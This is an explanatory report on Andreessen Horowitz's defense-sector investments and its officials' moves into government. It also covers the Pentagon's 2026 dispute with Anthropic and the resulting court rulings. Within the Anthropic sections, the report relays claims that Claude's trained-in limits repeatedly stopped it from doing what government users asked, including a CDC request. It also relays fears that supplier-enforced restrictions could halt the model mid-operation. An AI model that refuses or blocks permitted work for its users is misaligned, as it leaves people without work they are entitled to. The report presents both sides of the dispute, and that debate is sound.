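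The investors got their tax cuts in July 2025, when Congress allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment, domestic research and new factories at once. Trump had asked Congress for full deductions two weeks before the summit, so the policy did not originate there. Mathews noted that Vance had also made similar remarks about industry the Friday before, in Michigan. Vance presented the 10,000 manufacturing jobs added in February as an early result of the administration's policies, but manufacturers cut jobs over the rest of the year.

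### Why the founders backed Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz had announced their support for Trump on their podcast in July 2024, and each then gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee. They said they would back any candidate who favored "little tech", their term for startups. They objected to the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, and Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealized gains the final straw. The tax would have made some wealthy investors pay on the rising value of stakes they had not yet sold. That October, Horowitz told employees that he and his wife would also donate to Kamala Harris's campaign because they were friends of hers.

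In *a16z*, a page of commentary on the website Techdirt, Masnick doubts the stated reasons and thinks the founders wanted access and power. He points out that Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, a large company. He also quotes a long complaint from the podcast. The founders said they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but had "attempted and failed" to see Biden himself. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, without success.

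These quotations show that access mattered a great deal to the founders, but they don't show that policy was a pretext. Gensler's agency was suing Coinbase, a portfolio company, so a meeting with him would have been about policy. The founders' complaint does show how much they expected, since they felt shut out even after meeting three of the most senior people in the administration. Vice President Vance opened the firm's conference eight months after the podcast.

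### Moves between the firm and the government

By then, several of the firm's people had taken official or advisory posts. Krishnan had the most direct influence on a subject the firm cared about. Fortune (2025) credits him and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, with producing the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models, as a16z had long urged. Sacks, an investor from a different firm, was the more senior of the two and already shared many of these views, so nobody can say how much of the plan is Krishnan's.

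Scott Kupor, a16z's managing partner and first employee, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for the federal civil service. Neither he nor Krishnan took a job that controls military purchases. Trump also nominated Brian Quintenz, head of policy at the firm's crypto arm, to run the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, but withdrew the nomination in the fall of 2025 after the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini campaigned against it.

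People from both parties also moved from government to the firm. Anne Neuberger, who had handled cybersecurity and emerging technology on Biden's National Security Council, became an adviser to the firm. So did Patrick McHenry, a Republican who had chaired the House Financial Services Committee and worked on crypto legislation there. Matt Cronin appeared as the firm's senior national security adviser at Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* (2025), an invitation-only event in Washington.

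General Bryan Fenton joined the firm after retiring in 2025 as head of Special Operations Command, which oversees the group that took over Replicator. Federal law bars retired generals of his rank from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but they can still tell an investor how the Pentagon chooses what to buy. That knowledge may be as useful as lobbying to a firm deciding where to invest.

These hires give the firm knowledge and introductions, but they don't guarantee favorable treatment. According to *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners sit on the boards of competing companies, which a 1914 antitrust law restricts. The companies are Databricks and Fivetran, which both sell software for handling business data.

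### Andreessen's seat on the Defense Policy Board

On June 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, a committee of outsiders that has advised the Pentagon's civilian leaders since 1985. It advises on subjects including strategic planning and military modernization. The Department of War lists 15 members, with former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chairman. Hegseth had dismissed the previous members in April 2025, saying the Pentagon needed "fresh thinking", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026).

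The Defense Policy Board's membership reflects the coalition that Vance had tried to reconcile. Hegseth chose Andreessen and Theo Wold, a senior counselor at Palantir, along with Rachel Bovard and Daniel McCarthy. Bovard and McCarthy help govern the institute that publishes The American Conservative, a magazine long skeptical of foreign wars, according to Berger (2026) in *Andreessen, Anton, Masters Headline Conservative Defense Policy Board*. McCarthy had said there was "no reason" for the United States to join Israel's 12-day war with Iran in 2025.

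Critics object that Andreessen will advise on decisions that affect the value of his own firm's investments. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* names four a16z companies with Pentagon contracts (Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI) and counts at least eight board members with close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, worries that members could steer contracts or learn things that give their companies an advantage over competitors. Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), which relays his comments from The Guardian, adds that a16z has invested in at least three major defense contractors alongside 1789 Capital, Donald Trump Jr.'s investment fund.

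A board member would find it hard to steer a contract, because the board doesn't award contracts or write budgets. According to the Department of War's *Defense Policy Board*, it gives advice "in response to specific tasks" that Pentagon leaders set. Amey's concern about information is more serious, because an investor who hears early which threats worry the Pentagon most can better predict what it will buy in five years.

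The board has had similar conflicts before. In 2003, nine of its 30 members had ties to defense contractors, and Richard Perle resigned as chairman amid conflict-of-interest allegations. A board with no one from industry would also know less about what companies can build, and Andreessen has decades of experience judging new technology.

Board members serve without pay, and the Pentagon's notice renewing the board requires advice "free from conflict of interest". But federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars such advisers only from working on particular matters that affect their own finances, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, and doesn't usually cover broad policy. Andreessen would have to stay out of a decision about an Anduril contract, but he could probably recommend that the military rely much more on autonomous weapons, which would be worth far more to his firm. His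 financial disclosure stays sealed, according to *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether he stays out of the decisions he should. The Guardian asked the Pentagon and a16z about the appointments in August 2026, and neither replied.

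## The March 2026 summit: war with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

a16z held its fourth summit on March 3, 2026, again at the Waldorf Astoria. The United States had gone to war with Iran three days earlier, which reduced the Pentagon's attendance, according to Axios. The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The military kept using Claude in the war while it looked for replacements.

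Ulevitch told Axios that the government was buying faster and working with more startups, and that much of this happens "because you put people in the same room together". The firm has rarely credited its events so directly with changing how the government buys, though Ulevitch, as a host, has reason to view the conference favorably.

NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, who had flown to orbit twice on private SpaceX missions, walked onstage to Elton John's "Rocket Man". a16z is an investor in SpaceX, one of NASA's largest contractors. The firm also put startup founders on stage, including military veterans and former employees of SpaceX, Palantir, Anduril and Tesla.

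Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made the most news. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that the government will nationalize technology companies' technology if they take away white-collar jobs and also fail the military, and he used a slur for anyone who doubted it. Karp had a commercial interest, because Palantir gives the military access to other companies' AI models, including Claude, and limits on those models also limit what Palantir can sell. But his warning was plausible, since a week earlier Defense Secretary Hegseth had told Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

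### Emil Michael's interview

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. At the time he was also acting director of the Defense Innovation Unit. An a16z interviewer questioned him for almost half an hour, and the firm released the recording ten days later as The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026).

Michael said he had inherited 14 critical technology priorities, written in "technobabble" that nobody could remember, and cut them to six. Applied AI comes first. The others are biomanufacturing, supplying forces under attack, quantum and battlefield information systems, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons. His predecessor had published the old list in February 2022, though Michael said it had gone nearly a decade without changes. He also said that 1.2 million of the Pentagon's 3 million people had used AI within 90 days, up from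 80,000. That figure counts anyone who has tried any form of AI, so it is weak evidence of how much the military gained.

Michael agreed with much of what a16z has long argued about procurement. He wanted the Pentagon to describe what it needs in simple terms, such as a missile's range and payload, and to pay a fixed price instead of reimbursing a contractor's costs. A company that builds the product for less than that price would keep the savings. He said everyone wins, but the supplier also bears any overrun. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a fixed-price contract for tanker aircraft, and a startup could not survive a loss that large. He told founders that prime contractors still had the advantage in manufacturing, and that praise from officials means little unless the Pentagon is testing or buying the product.

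Michael spent most of his time on AI contracts. He said he had found dozens of restrictions in those signed under the Biden administration, including one against planning an operation that might lead to a strike. Commands responsible for the Middle East, the Pacific and Latin America all relied on the same model, with no second supplier. He feared that software designed to enforce the supplier's terms could stop in the middle of an operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an executive at the supplier asked whether the military had used its software in the raid. Michael said the question sent a chill up his spine.

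The Pentagon did depend on Claude, which was the only AI model authorized for classified work until shortly before the summit, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. But the Biden administration was only partly responsible. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, but the Pentagon adopted the version built for national security in March 2025 and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July, both while Trump was president. By the summit, Anthropic had also agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so the dispute was no longer about dozens of them.

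The interviewer agreed with Michael and did not put Anthropic's case to him. Neither man mentioned that Hegseth was formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in government work. Hegseth had announced the designation on February 27, so the summit can't have prompted it. His formal determination is dated the day of the summit and relies on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Asked whether the dispute was over, Michael said there was "still work to do". The next morning he sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

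### What Anthropic refused to allow

The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency may lawfully collect a lot of public information about people, but until recently it lacked the staff to combine and study that information for the whole population.

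Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons resembles any manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do, and it would weaken as models improved. Its objection to surveillance is a judgment about what the law should allow, and Michael had a stronger reply to that. He accepted on stage that the surveillance laws may need updating, but said that a company that decides this for 350 million people is trying to "be God". Anthropic could answer that it was only deciding what to sell.

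Ulevitch took Michael's side two weeks later in an interview with Semafor. He said he would not want to be the person the military calls to ask whether it may press the enter key, and that he trusted elected leaders and the oversight they work under. The firm also had a financial interest, having invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, both of which the Pentagon was bringing into classified work as alternatives to Anthropic.

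In a statement before the summit, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic said its question about the Maduro raid was routine. It also can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so in normal use nobody would call Anthropic for permission.

However, Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed such calls in December 2025 as a way to grant exceptions to the two prohibitions. Three days after the summit, he said on the *All-In* podcast that he had raised scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and that Anthropic had offered an exception each time, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he could not predict 20 years of uses. Anthropic disputes parts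 of his account. If Anthropic did propose the calls, that is the best evidence for Ulevitch's view, since a commander facing a missile has no time to phone a supplier.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, criticized the punishment of Anthropic more than the Pentagon's demand. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026), he called the designation "retribution". He said the government had created the designation to keep foreign technology out of the military and had used it against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He also said it was contradictory to call Claude a danger while using it to plan operations in Iran. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, predicted on the same panel that the country would regret the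 decision.

The contradiction is weaker than Scharre suggested, because a military can depend on a product it distrusts until it has a replacement. But Michael's argument is only a reason for the Pentagon to find more suppliers or stop buying from Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a changeover. The Pentagon did not need to restrict other contractors' use of Claude to end its own dependence. Hegseth's February announcement went further and barred those contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

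### The court rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. One of the laws, from 2010, requires that the risk come from an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. On August 27, 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misapplied the law. It found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It also cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's "very close" email as signs that officials did not fear sabotage.

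A broader 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains limits into its models and that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One refusal that the government cited in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

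The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that it lacks control over deployed models, because the military will need new versions and cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". It also held that the company did not need a bad motive for the law to apply. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at deception, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

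The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings, but not the disagreement about free speech. The California court saw retaliation for criticism, while the appeals court saw a customer responding to a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. The California court was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements, which contain most of the insults.

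The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, but the court had not decided by November 20. The outcome also matters to a16z's companies because, if motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could use the same law against a drone maker that builds in a limit the Pentagon dislikes.

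### Two claims in the firm's summit statement

In its statement for the summit, a16z wrote that the United States once led in 60 of the 64 most critical technologies and that China now leads in 57. The numbers match a 2024 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. For each technology, the institute determined which country's institutions had produced the largest share of the most-cited 10 percent of research papers, first for 2003 to 2007 and then for 2019 to 2023.

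The count therefore measures influential research, which may or may not lead to better products years later. China leads the count for advanced aircraft engines, for example, yet its new C919 airliner uses engines from a French-American company. Chinese researchers also tend to cite one another, which may raise their totals. The change over two decades is too large to dismiss, but a16z presented a lead in research as a lead in technology.

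The firm also wrote that the old prime contractors needed nearly 30 years to reach their first $100 million program, and that the kind of company it backs now needs less than five. Anduril and Saronic both fit this pattern. Anduril was three years old when the border agency made its towers a program of record, and not yet five when Special Operations Command gave it a counter-drone contract worth up to about $1 billion in January 2022. Saronic, which builds unmanned boats, started in 2022 and had a Navy production agreement worth up to $392 million by the end of 2025.

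The five-year figure describes the firm's biggest successes rather than its typical company. Others in its portfolio took longer. Skydio was about eight years old when it won its first large Army drone contract in 2022, worth up to $99.8 million over five years. Shield AI was about nine when the Coast Guard gave it a contract worth up to $198 million. The comparison is also unfair to the prime contractors. Boeing dates from 1916 and Lockheed from the 1920s, when the military bought few aircraft and $100 million was worth well over $1 billion in today's money.

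### The fund and its companies' contracts

The firm's current American Dynamism fund is almost certainly $1.176 billion, the amount a16z listed when it announced more than $15 billion of new funds in January 2026. Axios put the fund at just under $1.2 billion. Semafor reported $1.776 billion, which differs from a16z's figure by one digit, and called the number "carefully chosen", presumably for the year of American independence. Ulevitch also told Axios that the firm had essentially doubled the fund, which supports the lower figure because the previous fund was $600 million.

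The companies' valuations have risen much faster than the fund has. At the time of the summit, Anduril was raising about $4 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, with a16z as one of two lead investors. Axios reported that Saronic, Base Power and the missile maker Castelion were each worth billions. Base Power sells home batteries, so its value doesn't depend on the Pentagon.

Later that month the Army signed an agreement to buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years. The agreement combined more than 120 existing purchasing arrangements, so officials almost certainly began negotiating it before the summit. As with most such contracts, the amount is a maximum, and the Army may spend far less.

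The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* found that nine AI companies with Pentagon work had $5.8 billion earmarked for them in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's budget. The five largest prime contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. The Bulletin picked the nine for their AI work, so its total is only a rough guide to the share that goes to weapons startups like Anduril and Saronic.

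An exact share is hard to calculate because the Pentagon increasingly buys through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules. The public database of federal contracts omits them, according to the Bulletin, and government auditors found in September 2025 that the Pentagon's own data on them was poor. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of them in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. The agreements save startups months of paperwork, and a16z promoted them in 2025. But Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who had encouraged their use in some cases, told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption.

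### Objections to the sector's political money

The same nine companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said the industry had become influential in national security policy and that leading AI companies portray too much regulation as a security risk.

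Other critics worry more about how public money is spent. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, compared the startup boom to the Gold Rush. He expects many of the startups to fail and said taxpayers' money would sustain the boom in the meantime. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued that the Pentagon has adopted venture capital's preference for speed and risk, which enriches investors but is a poor fit for an army.

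The prime contractors still spend far more on politics, as the Bulletin acknowledges, and a company that wants to compete with them has reason to lobby too. The increase in donations also doesn't show that the donations changed any vote, since both parties already wanted faster procurement. But the figures for the nine companies probably understate the sector's political spending because they leave out its investors. In August 2025, a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI, and the firm was among its main donors. Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board ten months after the launch.
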